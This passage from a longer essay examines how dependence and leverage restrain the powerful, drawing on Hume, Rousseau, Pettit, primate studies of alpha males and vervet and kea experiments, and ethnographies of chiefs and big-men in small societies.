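Hume's remarks about women suggest how the unarmed might also benefit. He says that men, when united, are strong enough in every country to keep women in slavery, and that in many nations they do. But he thinks women's charm and skill in dealing with men make them "commonly able to break the confederacy" and share in society's rights. His account is condescending and far too cheerful, since English law in 1751 gave husbands control of most of their wives' property. Still, he describes a real mechanism. Many members of a strong group want the affection or help of people in the weaker group, and some will act against their own group to get it.

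Leverage over individual members of a strong group gives the weak limited protection, because it tends to win only individual favours. A man can give way to his wife at home and still support the law that puts her in his power, because his concession gets him what he wants and changing the law would not. To change the rules, the weak usually need many members of the strong group to break with it together. Where the strong have no close dealings with the weak, as with many of the Europeans who took land from Indians, there may be few personal ties to lead them to do so.

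### Needing a master

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that dependence made people less safe from each other. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he imagines early humans wandering alone in forests that fed them all. A strong man could steal another's fruit or take his cave, but he argues that the strong man could not make him obey, because someone driven from one tree could go to another. To keep a servant, the strong man would have to watch him constantly and tie him up at night for fear that he would escape or kill him, which would be more trouble than doing the work himself. If a noise made the strong man turn his head, the captive could disappear into the forest for good.

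Rousseau concludes that nobody can enslave a man without first making him unable to do without someone else. He traces this dependence to ironworking and farming, which required some people to feed others and led to the division of the land. Once owners held all the land, those without any could live only by getting food from the rich, through service or theft.

Rousseau also thinks need corrupts the strong. His solitary man has no wish to harm other people because he does not need them. Once people live together, the rich need services and the poor need help, and each becomes deceitful because he has to make others see some profit, real or apparent, in working for him. Rousseau adds that a man is driven to mistreat those he needs when he cannot frighten them and sees no advantage in serving them. Angell's rower had to keep the bailer alive because he needed him, but for Rousseau that same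 need would be the rower's only reason to control the bailer.

Both points have some force. Nobody enslaves people whose labour is worthless to them, so being useful can attract danger as well as protection. But Rousseau's claim about how servitude begins is most convincing when one man faces another. Slave traders captured many people who needed nothing from them, using guards, ships and chains to do what a lone captor could not. His wording partly allows for this, since a master may *put* someone in a position of dependence. A captive far from home needs his captor for food because the captor took him there. Force can therefore create dependence, which then does less to start slavery than to make it easier to maintain.

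### The considerate master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that servants are still unfree even if their master treats them well because he needs their work. Pettit draws on the Roman idea that a free person has no master, and defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices more or less at will, whether or not anyone uses it. Interference includes taking an option away, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening any of these. Domination in this sense is broader than dominance, which rests on force. An employer who can fire people at will may have only leverage over them, but Pettit still counts that power as domination.

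In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit explains the idea by adapting an image from Isaiah Berlin, who compared free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could close any of them. A person might walk through whichever door she liked, but only because the doorkeeper allowed it. The slave of a kindly Roman master was in this position, as is the wife of a considerate husband where the law gives husbands power over their wives. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says that staff have latitude but not liberty if their employer could fire them for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time.

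Other philosophers think this standard condemns too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes feminist objections that the standard makes a devoted carer look like a tyrant, because she could harm her patient even though she never would. One alternative is to call power domination only when someone abuses it. Another is to say that laws and watchful neighbours can take the power away by penalising abuse. The patient may have nothing the carer needs, so these penalties have to come from other people.

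The encyclopedia also reports that Pettit and Frank Lovett, another philosopher in this tradition, think only an outside check on the powerful can reduce domination, not self-restraint. This raises the question of whether a master's need for his servants is an outside check or just another reason for him to restrain himself.

In some cases, a powerful person's need for others seems to be an outside check on him. Pettit measures domination partly by how little difficulty or danger the stronger party would face in interfering. He also accepts that the law need not supply all of that difficulty, since social norms or the prospect of ostracism can be enough to keep a richer person from misusing some powers. If a bully's neighbours can check him by refusing to dine with him, his cook should be able to check him by refusing to cook. One way to tell whether a master faces an outside check is to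 ask what would happen if he turned cruel. If only kindness had kept him gentle, nothing would stop him, but if his cook could leave and he had no hope of finding another, he would still lose his dinner by mistreating the cook.

In Emerson's account, the master's dependence on his cook rests on how few other cooks there are and how much he cares about good food. He cannot end the shortage just by wanting to, but he can easily come to care less about food. Need is therefore a more reliable check when it is for something the strong cannot stop wanting, such as grain, than when it is for something like music. Even then, Pettit's worry remains if the master could find a substitute, because the servants' good treatment would depend on whether he chose to look for one.

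### When each side needs the other

The usual reply to Rousseau and Pettit is that dependence leads to domination when it is one-sided. If a servant would lose 80 by leaving and the master would lose 5, the master can demand almost anything by threatening dismissal. If both would lose 80, either can threaten to end the arrangement, but he would lose as much as the other by doing so.

Equal power does not always make people safe. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines a Wild West town where everyone is a superb shot, whoever fires first almost certainly kills, and nobody punishes or avenges a killing. Schmidt argues that the townspeople dominate one another even though they have equal power. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees. He argues that if equals could dominate each other, domination would no longer mean being under a master or having a lower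 status, which is what seems wrong with having even a kindly master.

Life in that town is frightening because a gunman can escape the danger his victim poses by shooting first. Mutual dependence is different, since a rower who throws the person bailing overboard still drowns. Fear of retaliation can give people a reason to strike early, as Hobbes saw, but need gives no such reason as long as the stronger party can neither replace the other nor take what it needs by force. Need therefore has a real advantage over fear, which neither objection refutes.

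Dependence that looks equal can still be one-sided. A factory owner may need the whole workforce as much as it needs him, while each worker needs him far more than he needs that worker. The workers balance the relationship only if they are actually able to act together. The mere possibility is not enough, because almost any group could act together, and if that were enough, everyone would always be at the mercy of everyone else.

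Lovett's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is to count a group as dominating someone only if it is a "latent team", meaning that its members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Students who dislike a professor could drive him from the room, but if none expects the others to join in, he can ignore the possibility. A homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant cannot ignore the diners, because each of them can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. Pettit adds that people must know they would have this backing before they have power over anyone. These distinctions apply equally to a workforce trying to restrain an employer. Workers do not restrain an employer if each would strike knowing that the others would, but none of them knows it.

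### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about particular relationships, and the answers can differ for guards and farmhands under the same ruler.

1. **Can the strong take the help by force?** An overseer can see whether someone has dug a ditch, but not whether someone has listened carefully. The easier it is to compel good work, the more a strong party's need becomes a motive for coercion, as it did under slavery and serfdom.
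2. **Can the strong replace the helpers?** The answer may change within a few years, while laws and habits that grew up around the old need last longer.
3. **Can the helpers leave?** Rousseau's forest protected people who had no weapons and no allies, but only until others claimed the land.
4. **Can the helpers act together?** One servant who quits may be only a nuisance, while a thousand who quit on the same day can bring a city to a halt. Hobbes's weak men also had to join together if they could not kill in secret, so people who cannot trust one another lose much of their power to frighten as well as their power to refuse.

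## Whether dominant animals hold back because they need others

Other animals have no laws or wages, so the effect of need alone on the strong should be easier to see in them. In many group-living species, observers can rank the males by who gives way to whom. The top-ranking male, or alpha, usually fathers the most young but seldom all of them. Since male mammals compete for mates more fiercely than for almost anything else, biologists have long asked why the strongest male leaves any matings to his rivals.

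Lower-ranking males may get to mate because the dominant male cannot stop them. *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*, a study of bonobos, describes this incomplete-control account. A strong male can guard one receptive female, but if three are receptive at once, the other two are free to mate with his rivals. Each extra rival also makes guarding harder.

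According to the concession account, the alpha could keep other males away but lets some of them mate because he needs their help, mostly in fights. If so, these subordinates have leverage in Lewis's sense.

Subordinates might get the same number of matings whether the alpha concedes them or merely fails to guard every female. But his need for subordinates protects them only if the concession account is right. Otherwise, a stronger or more watchful alpha would leave them with no matings.

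### The price of keeping a subordinate

Biologists have worked out how much a dominant animal would have to give up to keep a useful subordinate in its group. They call this minimum a staying incentive. Suppose a dominant animal would produce 1 unit of offspring alone, an unrelated subordinate would produce *x* alone, and the two together would produce *k*. If the subordinate gets a share *p* of the group's output, it does at least as well by staying as by leaving when *p* × *k* is at least *x*. The smallest share that will keep it is therefore

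*p* = *x* / *k*

If *k* is 1.8 and *x* is 0.3, then *p* is 0.3 / 1.8, or about 17%. The subordinate gets 0.3, the same as it would have had alone, and the dominant keeps 1.5, which is 50% more than the 1 it would have had alone. In general, the dominant gains from keeping the subordinate whenever *k* − *x* is more than 1.

| Group output (*k*) | Subordinate's output alone (*x*) | Smallest share that keeps it (*p*) | Subordinate gets | Dominant gets |
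|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 17% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 12.5% | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 33% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.8 |

If the subordinate becomes more useful and *k* rises to 2.4, the subordinate still gets only 0.3, and the dominant takes the whole gain. A better outside option raises what the subordinate gets, but at an *x* of 0.9 the dominant would have to give up so much that it would do better alone, so it drives the subordinate away.

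The subordinate does so badly because the dominant sets the share in the model. In the first row, any share between 0.3 and 0.8 for the subordinate would suit both animals. In the model, the dominant keeps the entire difference, but a subordinate that two dominants wanted might get some of it.

Some dominant animals also get something in return for their tolerance. *Biological trade and markets* describes the lazuli bunting, a songbird whose territory owners let dull-coloured young males settle at the edges of their land. The young male gets a place to breed, while the owner mates with his partner and may father some of the chicks he raises.

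The last row of the table makes the model hard to apply to chimpanzees. Male chimpanzees usually spend their lives in the community they were born in, and males from neighbouring communities may attack one who leaves. The Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal (1986), in *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees*, doubts that leaving is a realistic option for males in the wild. If *x* is close to zero, an alpha doesn't have to offer other males anything to make them stay. Any concessions he makes must be in return for something a male can withhold without leaving, and the obvious candidate is support against rivals. The relevant outside option is then what a male could get by backing somebody else.

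### Kingmakers

De Waal watched males change sides in this way in a large chimpanzee colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. In 1976 the oldest male, Yeroen, lost the top position to Luit. About a year later Yeroen joined a much younger male, Nikkie, and together they overthrew Luit. Nikkie became alpha, but he depended completely on Yeroen, because Luit could have beaten either of them alone.

The observers recorded 234 matings from 1978 to 1981. In Nikkie's first year as alpha, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as Nikkie. In the second year, both Nikkie and Luit overtook Yeroen. De Waal thinks Yeroen and Nikkie had a kind of deal, in which Yeroen supported Nikkie's rank in return for access to females, and that Nikkie stopped keeping his side of it.

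The collapse of Yeroen and Nikkie's alliance fits this reading. On 4 July 1980 Luit climbed towards a receptive female, and Yeroen screamed and held out his hand to Nikkie for help. Nikkie walked away, and Yeroen jumped on him from behind and bit him. Two days later the keepers found Yeroen and Nikkie badly injured after a night in the males' sleeping cage, while Luit had one scratch. Luit became alpha overnight, apparently without having to fight for it.

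Yeroen's early mating success is consistent with a concession by Nikkie, but Nikkie may also have been unable to stop him when Yeroen and Luit acted together. When Nikkie approached a receptive female, Yeroen got Luit to help against him, and when Luit approached her, Yeroen got Nikkie to help against Luit. Yeroen mated less once the other two stopped helping him against each other.

Wild males have switched allies just as readily. De Waal mentions that the primatologist Toshisada Nishida saw an older subordinate use a strategy like Yeroen's. This male, Kamemanfu, ranked last of three adult males in a group of 27 chimpanzees in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains. He first supported the alpha and later helped the second-ranking male depose him. The deposed alpha had been the only male to mate, and he lost that privilege completely. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in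 wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) cites cases in small wild and captive groups where subordinates mated disproportionately often while higher-ranking males depended on their support.

Another Mahale male lost his allies and later gained one. *A Rival Yesterday Is a Friend Today* (Hosaka 1995) describes how Ntologi ruled for nearly twelve years until two males, Kalunde and Nsaba, together drove him out in 1991. He spent most of the next year away from the other males. When Kalunde and Nsaba fell out, Ntologi returned as alpha and at once began sharing meat with Kalunde and grooming him, although Kalunde had led the revolt. Ntologi remained alpha for another three years and three months.

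During that time Ntologi tried to keep Kalunde and Nsaba apart. Kalunde sometimes went off with Nsaba and even joined him in attacking Ntologi, but returned to Ntologi each time. Hosaka thinks Kalunde was showing that he was ready to change partners. If so, he was acting like an employee who lets the boss hear about another job offer. Ntologi treated Kalunde well, but he was harsh to Nsaba throughout and wouldn't even let Nsaba groom him.

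In each of these cases, a male's leverage came from a close contest between two others. Yeroen's later history suggests that such leverage can disappear quickly. After Luit died in September 1980, Nikkie became alpha again and had a near monopoly on mating, although he and Yeroen were soon as close as before. Their new common rival, Dandy, had ranked below all three. Nikkie may have conceded less because he now needed less help, though mating records from a single group are not enough to establish this.

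### Thirty-six years of matings

Researchers need records of many alphas to generalise beyond a few famous males. The longest come from Gombe National Park, also in Tanzania. Joel Bray, Ian Gilby and Anne Pusey analysed several thousand matings there, over 36 years and the reigns of eight alphas, according to *Chimpanzee males court friends in high places* (2016), a press release from Arizona State University.

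The results gave the most support to incomplete control. The alpha was less likely to be the one mating when more males or more receptive females were around. With more males present, a subordinate's rank also had more effect on his chances of mating, as one would expect if males were competing for females the alpha could not guard. But males who spent more time grooming with the alpha were also more likely to mate while he was there. This result supports concessions, because inattention is a poor explanation when the alpha can see a rival mating and does nothing.

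Feldblum and colleagues used genetic tests to identify the fathers of 56 infants at Gombe. Alpha males fathered 20% of them. Males at each rank from second to tenth fathered roughly 7 to 10%, so rank made little difference below the top position.

Subordinate males with stronger bonds to the alpha tended to father more offspring. For each standard deviation increase in bond strength, a male's odds of fathering a given infant rose by a factor of 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.02). On average, about twelve males were old enough to father each infant, so each had about an 8% chance. An odds ratio of 1.44 would raise that to about 11%. Feldblum and colleagues found no such effect for bonds with the second-ranked male, so the result doesn't just reflect an advantage for sociable males or for males with any high-ranking friend.

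The estimated benefit is modest, and the true benefit could be close to zero. Having many close companions of any rank helped a subordinate more than closeness to the alpha did. The odds ratio was 1.76, which would raise an 8% chance to about 13%. Males with many companions also tended to form coalitions with males who were not allies of each other, as Yeroen had. These correlations may also be fragile, since Feldblum's earlier thesis, *The Social and Reproductive Behavior of Male Chimpanzees in Gombe National Park*, found no link between how well connected a male was and how many young he fathered.

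Grooming does not help an alpha win fights, but allies do, and Duffy and colleagues (2007) found that alphas let males mate if those males had supported them in fights. Geladas, monkeys that graze in the Ethiopian highlands, show what an alpha might gain from such tolerance. A gelada leader lives with several females, and bachelors try to take them from him. Some leaders tolerate a second male, who fathers a few of the young, and these leaders tend to keep their position longer. This may be because the second male helps keep the bachelors away, or because only strong, secure leaders can risk having another male nearby.

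Chimpanzee studies have the same weakness. A male who sits near the alpha is also near the females the alpha is guarding, and may get more chances to mate without the alpha noticing. Or a healthy, skilful male may be both a more attractive friend and a more successful suitor, which Feldblum and colleagues accept they cannot rule out. Gilby has suggested comparing alphas, since a large, secure one may have little to gain from concessions, while a smaller, less secure one may need friends. But a small alpha is probably also worse at chasing others away, so he would get a smaller share of matings under either account.

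The two accounts also overlap in principle. The anthropologist David Watts (1998) found that top-ranking chimpanzees sometimes guarded a female together and tolerated each other's matings. Two males did this when a lone male would have got less than half of the matings, and three did it when a lone male would have got less than a third. A male who could get 40% alone does better by guarding with a partner and taking 50%. He shares both because he lacks control and because he needs his partner, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real reason.

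Bonobos are hard to explain by incomplete control alone. Their groups at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, have about 2.8 adult males for every receptive female, compared with 4.2 among chimpanzees at Mahale and 12.3 at Gombe. With so many females receptive at once, researchers expected bonobo males to share fatherhood more evenly. Yet *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba* reports that alphas fathered 9 of 11 infants, compared with 20% for alphas at Gombe. Male bonobos seldom fight as a team, so an alpha may have little reason to let other males mate in return for their support. But females may also prefer him, and mothers help their sons to mate, so this evidence, too, is only suggestive.

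### Making a weak animal useful

An experimenter can separate need from control by making a subordinate more useful without making it stronger. Primatologists have done this with vervet monkeys, which groom one another for much of the day. Grooming takes time that a monkey could spend feeding, so it can be traded for other benefits. According to Watts's *Reciprocity and Interchange in the Social Relationships of Wild Male Chimpanzees*, such trade requires that animals cannot take what they want from each other by force. Biologists call the result a biological market, and they expect its exchange rates to follow supply and demand.

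Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, tested this on two wild groups of monkeys in South Africa. They taught one low-ranking female in each group to open a box of apple pieces that the others could see but not reach. Yong (2009), in *Monkeynomics*, explains that a researcher released the lid by remote control when the trained female touched it. No other monkey could open the box, however strong it was.

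Before the experiment, the low-ranking female groomed others much more than they groomed her. Once she could provide food, the balance tipped sharply in her favour. The researchers then added a second box and taught another low-ranking female to open it. The second female began to receive more grooming, while the first lost about half of what she had gained, according to *Vervet monkeys*, a web page by one of the experimenters.

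Lawler's bargaining experiments largely left out this hard case, in which the weak party is useful but harmless. The females had no new allies and no new way of hurting anyone, so fear cannot explain why the others treated them better. But they gained only a few more minutes of grooming, which is a far smaller sacrifice for a dominant monkey than losing a mating would be for an alpha chimpanzee.

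The drop after the second female appeared may not be the effect of a replacement, because Yong reports that the researchers divided the food between the two boxes. The group had depended on the first female for all of the food and now depended on her for half, so her value would have halved even if no monkey had thought of the second female as competition. A stricter test would be to teach the second female to open the first one's box, so that the group could lose either of them and still eat as much as before. If what each female receives depends on supply and demand, both would then get much less.

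*What you have, not who you know* reports a similar result from a later provider experiment in another group of monkeys. Before the experiment, the provider received 4 more bouts of grooming than she gave. During it, she received 18 more, while the group's average difference stayed near zero. Only 2 of 22 bouts came within an hour of her opening the box, so the others were apparently not grooming her in immediate exchange for food. They may have come to treat her as a generally valuable companion, which would give her some protection between meals, but the evidence comes from a single female and only just reaches statistical significance.

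Needing a subordinate does not always bring the ranks closer together. In a follow-up with the same South African vervets, Riccardo Pansini had animals from two classes of different sizes cooperate for food they could share. The resulting paper, listed in *Vervet monkeys*, reported that the cooperation increased the segregation between ranks.

### Learning to stand back

A weak animal benefits more from strong animals keeping their distance than from being groomed. In *Vervet monkey solve a multi-player 'forbidden-circle' game by queuing to learn restraint*, Fruteau, van Damme and Noe (2013) trained a low-ranking female in each of three groups to open a container with a large amount of food, but only when every monkey that ranked above her was outside an imaginary circle around the container. Nobody showed the other monkeys where the circle was.

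The monkeys learned by trial and error, one at a time from the highest-ranking down, that the female would not open the container while they were near. Those that had already learned this had to wait patiently for the rest. The researchers saw no sign that the monkeys taught or copied one another, or that the top-ranking ones made others keep back. Once all of them had learned, the female opened the container almost as soon as a trial began.

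Dominant animals can learn to hold back from a weak one whose help they want, but all of them have to do it, because a single monkey that kept rushing in could deprive the whole group of its meal. The female's training also gave her an unusual advantage, a firm rule about when to refuse. And the others only had to stand back briefly before a large meal, so we can't infer much about how they would have behaved if she had wanted half the food.

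Kea, large parrots from New Zealand, had much more trouble. Schwing, Meaux and colleagues (2021), in *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, gave captive birds a wooden box whose baited floor dropped open only when two birds pulled two chains at the same time. Each bird had already learned to open the box alone with one chain. With two chains, pairs failed in all the first 80 trials. The researchers then let the higher-ranking bird succeed with one chain before they added the other, hoping it would guard only the chain it knew, but the pairs failed another 56 times.

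The dominant bird usually ruined its own chance to eat by chasing its partner away from the chains. It depended completely on that partner because there was no third bird to take its place, and both would have eaten if the dominant bird had stood still. In Emerson's story of the playmates, a child can gain power over another without either understanding why. But needing the other party gives the stronger one no reason to hold back unless it notices that need.

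The kea succeeded only when the researchers put the box in front of 16 adults at once. The top-ranking bird, Jo, could not chase all of them, and within two minutes two middle-ranking birds had opened the box. In the fourth trial Jo took over one of the chains and opened the box with another bird's help. The researchers removed the highest-ranking birds in turn so that the others could learn too, and the kea opened the box in 40 of the session's 42 trials.

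Afterwards, dominant birds chased others from the box much less, even in small groups. The researchers later tested groups of four with four chains, so that every bird had to pull. These groups succeeded in about 71% of first trials, compared with 28% in the earlier tests with two chains. The birds had more practice by then, so the improvement may not have come from every bird being needed.

Schwing and colleagues detected no link between how evenly the birds divided the food and how often they succeeded. But they had placed the food so that a dominant bird could usually steal only one or two extra pieces. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether dominant birds will let weaker ones work than about how much food they will leave them.

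Losing control changed how Jo the kea behaved, so this case links the two accounts of the alpha male. A dominant animal that can keep all others away may never learn how much it would gain from their help. If it loses control for a while, it may learn to make concessions and continue making them later.

### When subordinates use force

Alphas also have good reason to fear the animals around them. At Arnhem, Yeroen kept trying to restore his alliance with Nikkie after Luit became alpha. On the night of 12 September 1980, the two almost certainly attacked Luit together in the sleeping cage, biting off several toes and both testicles. Luit died the next evening. Nobody saw the fight, but Luit was at least as strong as either of the others, and Nikkie had no scratches. In 2011, several wild male chimpanzees at Mahale also killed Pimu, the alpha of their own community.

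Luit accounted for only one of the 19 matings that observers recorded during his ten weeks in charge. De Waal suggests that fear of a coalition may have inhibited him. His restraint did not protect him, because neither Yeroen nor Nikkie needed him as alpha. Yeroen had done better when Nikkie was in charge, and Nikkie had lost the top position to Luit.

The killings make every concession by a male chimpanzee harder to interpret. A subordinate who is strong enough to help the alpha is usually strong enough to help someone else attack him. An alpha who lets such a male mate may be trying to gain his support or to protect himself. Only the vervet females were useful without being dangerous, and the others groomed them and were patient with them in return.

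Female bonobos restrain males who are larger than they are, and researchers have proposed both force and leverage as explanations. Females form coalitions that chase and attack males, so a male who bullies one female may have to face several. Males also cannot easily tell when a female is fertile, because the swelling that signals fertility in many primates is unreliable in bonobos. According to Nautilus, this might help the female because a male who doesn't know when she is fertile does better to stay around and be agreeable than to force a single mating. His need for her cooperation would then protect her even if she had no allies.

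The study that Nautilus reported on in 2025 compared these explanations and found that coalitions helped females gain power over males. It found no strong evidence that hidden fertility was a key driver, although the bonobo researcher Zanna Clay thinks the idea deserves more work. Bonobos are one of the few species in which the physically weaker sex often has more power, and females seem to owe that power more to fighting together than to having something males cannot take.

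## What restrains chiefs and leaders in small societies

People in many small societies can leave a leader by walking to another camp where they have relatives or friends. A leader who wants followers therefore has to give them a reason to stay. Leaving is far more dangerous for a male chimpanzee, who risks attack by strangers outside his community, so an alpha can treat his subordinates badly and still keep most of them.

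### Chiefs who give but cannot command

The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss (1944), in *The Social and Psychological Aspects of Chieftainship in a Primitive Tribe*, described chiefs among the Nambikwara, who lived in small wandering bands in western Brazil. A Nambikwara chief could not force anyone to obey, and families who thought him greedy or incompetent could join another band. Lévi-Strauss later wrote that a new chief's popularity depended a great deal on his generosity. Some chiefs, tired of requests, cried out that everything was gone and somebody else should do the giving.

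In *Society Against the State* (1974), another French anthropologist, Pierre Clastres, collected reports of similar chiefs from most of South America outside the Andes. Following the American anthropologist Robert Lowie, he says that a chief had to make peace, give things away and speak well. When two men quarrelled, the chief could only try to persuade them to make peace, and if he failed, a feud might follow. In many groups he had to make a speech every day, which the Toba and the Trumai, at least, often ignored. Clastres quotes a visitor who wrote that in some tribes you could recognise the chief because he had the fewest possessions and the shabbiest ornaments. If a chief stopped giving, most of his people would soon leave him, so he often worked harder than anyone else.

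In most of these societies the chief could have several wives, while most other men could have only one. Clastres argues that nothing a chief could make or say was worth as much to the group as the women it gave him, so he rejects the apparent explanation that the group traded wives for gifts and speeches. He concludes that these societies saw coercive power as a mortal danger and unconsciously kept the chief's office weak by setting it apart from ordinary exchange.

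Clastres's own evidence suggests that the chief could not give orders because he needed his followers and they could leave. This explanation is simpler than Clastres's claim about the unconscious intentions of a whole society, which seems hard to test. The chief's wives helped him keep his followers by doing much of the work that let him meet people's demands. The women therefore bore some of the burden of his generosity, and his need to please the other men may have given them little protection.

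Chiefs had real power in war. Among the Tupinamba of Brazil, according to Clastres, nobody challenged a chief's authority during an expedition, but a council of elders watched him closely in peacetime. Clastres attributes the chief's wartime authority to the threat from outside. Warriors may also have obeyed because they could not easily leave while deep in enemy country.

Clastres also mentions a few peoples in the north-west of the continent whose chiefs had authority at all times. He attributes this to a cultural tradition closer to that of the Andes. But some peoples of that region, such as the Achagua and the Chibcha, also enslaved their weaker neighbours. A chief with captives to work for him loses less when a free follower leaves, so slavery may have helped weaken the usual restraint on these chiefs.

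### Leaders who take too much

Followers restrained leaders in a similar way in western Melanesia, which includes New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins (1963), in *Poor Man, Rich Man, Big-Man, Chief*, describes the "big-man", who inherits no office and has to build his own following. He helps young men pay for their marriages, takes in widows and orphans, and marries several wives, who grow food for his pigs. The men in his faction, who rarely number more than eighty, feel obliged to obey him, but other big-men's followers do not. Among the Siuai of Bougainville, an outsider given an order would typically reply, "Do it yourself. I'm not your fool."

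A big-man becomes famous by giving outsiders more than they can repay, which puts him in conflict with his own people. Suppose twenty households each give him five pigs, and he gives all 100 to a rival. If the rival later returns 90, the households get nearly all their pigs back. If the rival can return only 40, the big-man has won the contest, but his followers are 60 pigs poorer. The Siuai call this "eating the leader's renown."

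Discontented followers may desert a big-man or, in extreme cases, kill him. Around the Paniai lakes in western New Guinea, people have killed rich men for being selfish, after persuading the victims' own sons or brothers to shoot the first arrow. Sahlins concludes that a big-man's best defence is to stop pushing so hard for fame.

Big-men therefore need their followers and have reason to fear them, and both the need and the reason for fear grow as they take more. Since Sahlins treats killing as the extreme case, most big-men probably had more cause to worry about losing their followers than about being killed by them. He gives no counts, though, and the Siuai put up with much hardship before they turned on a leader.

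The greatest Polynesian chiefs, in places such as Hawaii and Tahiti, escaped many of these limits. Some ruled tens of thousands of people, and they held offices that existed before them and would outlast them. A chief could forbid people to harvest a crop to save it for a public project. His storehouses of food and cloth supported officials, priests and armed men. Sahlins stresses that these retainers depended on the chief for their living, whereas a big-man depends on his faction for his wealth.

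As Hume would have pointed out, the chief still needed his executioners as a group, but each of them probably needed the storehouse far more than the chief needed him. The storehouses also discouraged ordinary people from leaving, because they made chiefs harder to do without. The Hawaiian historian David Malo compared the people to rats, which will not desert a pantry while they think there is food in it.

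Hawaiians could still rebel. Malo lists several kings whom the people killed for demanding too much, and says that some of the early kings had "a wholesome fear of the people". Where the threat of leaving had weakened, fear of revolt may have done more to restrain chiefs. But Malo relied on oral traditions, which he warned would contain mistakes. Sahlins jokingly called his own approach "The Method of Uncontrolled Comparison", and the islands he compared differed in many ways besides how much their leaders needed followers.

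### Followers who dominate their leader

The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that followers restrain leaders mainly by dominating them. In a 1993 survey of 48 small societies, not all of them foragers, he looked for the ways that ordinary people keep leaders from becoming bosses. He concluded that these societies have a "reverse dominance hierarchy", with the followers collectively on top. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, he credits earlier researchers, among them Woodburn, with noticing that people in such societies hold one another back on purpose.

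Some of the methods Boehm describes are forms of leverage, in which people withdraw their help by ignoring a bossy leader, disobeying him, replacing him or moving away. Others are forms of dominance, in which a group uses force to drive a man out or kill him. Ostracism is harder to classify, because a group that stops talking to someone only withholds its company, but a person who has nowhere else to go may suffer more from this than from a beating.

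*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual sanctions against leaders put little burden on the group and seldom involve physical punishment. Rarer, harsher sanctions could still do more to restrain leaders, because people might remember a single execution for a generation.

In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm argues that humans are as inclined to dominate one another as other apes are. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas also form small coalitions against individuals who dominate them. Boehm thinks that humans extended this to whole bands with the help of language and hunting weapons. Language let victims report what a bully had done without witnesses, and weapons let weaker men kill stronger ones from a distance, as Bingham also argued. A band still had to be nearly unanimous before it acted, because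 a bare majority that punished a man might have to fight his allies.

Boehm's account works best for violent men who do not want followers. Refusing to help such a man does little good if he can take food or wives on his own. The account is less convincing for chiefs who work harder than anyone else. Fear of execution could easily stop a chief from giving orders, but his need for followers seems a better explanation of why he spends his days making arrows to give away. But the killings at Paniai suggest that people can also frighten a leader into being generous.

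Keeping leaders weak protects followers from them, but it also leaves followers less safe from one another. Boehm observes that nomadic foragers give their leaders too little power to be much use in settling serious conflicts.

### Leaving and acting together

Thomson and colleagues looked for both withdrawal and force in older accounts of four African hunter-gatherer groups: the Mbuti of the Congolese rainforest, the Hadza of Tanzania, the San of southern Africa, and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. They took 666 paragraphs from 73 documents in a database of ethnographies, most of which describe fieldwork between 1950 and 1985. They noted which of six mechanisms for maintaining equality each paragraph mentioned and dropped the 123 that mentioned none, leaving 543.

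| Share of paragraphs that mention each mechanism | Mbuti | Hadza | San | Okiek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from place to place | 24% | 48% | 30% | 5% |
| Open access to resources and roles | 29% | 21% | 41% | 26% |
| Sharing and transfer of goods | 24% | 30% | 36% | 19% |
| Informal leadership without coercion | 28% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Group decisions and settling disputes | 46% | 48% | 31% | 47% |
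| Reinforcing social norms | 72% | 48% | 45% | 30% |
| Number of paragraphs | 160 | 33 | 307 | 43 |

These percentages record what anthropologists chose to write about, which may differ from what mattered most in people's lives. The Okiek figure for moving comes from just two paragraphs.

Mbuti, Hadza and San people could leave a domineering person without giving up property or anything else important. A family could also leave on its own, without the others' agreement. Camps changed so often that no central figure could gain much power over group decisions.

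Mbuti and San people also acted together against anyone who tried to rise above the rest. They mocked him, sang songs about his behaviour or criticised him in front of the camp. The !Kung, one of the San peoples, used their word for "chief" as an insult. The Mbuti sometimes refused an antisocial person a share of the meat. If none of this worked, the group could make him so unwelcome that he left, or in rare cases expel him. Acting together took more organisation than moving away, but it let people stay with their relatives.

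The Hadza relied less on joint decisions. Every man had a bow and poisoned arrows, and although killings were rare, everyone knew they were possible. Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest was close to literally true of Hadza men, so their leaders had reason to restrain themselves even if they needed no one.

Leaving was harder for the Okiek. Family lines held rights to honey in particular stretches of forest, and men inherited hives and livestock from their fathers. The Okiek also regarded strangers as potential enemies. Anyone who left therefore gave up income and safety. Thomson and colleagues found fewer ways of keeping people equal among the Okiek than in the other three groups. Councils of elders and initiated men made the decisions. But the Okiek had no chief who could command them, so difficulty in leaving a group does not by itself produce a despot.

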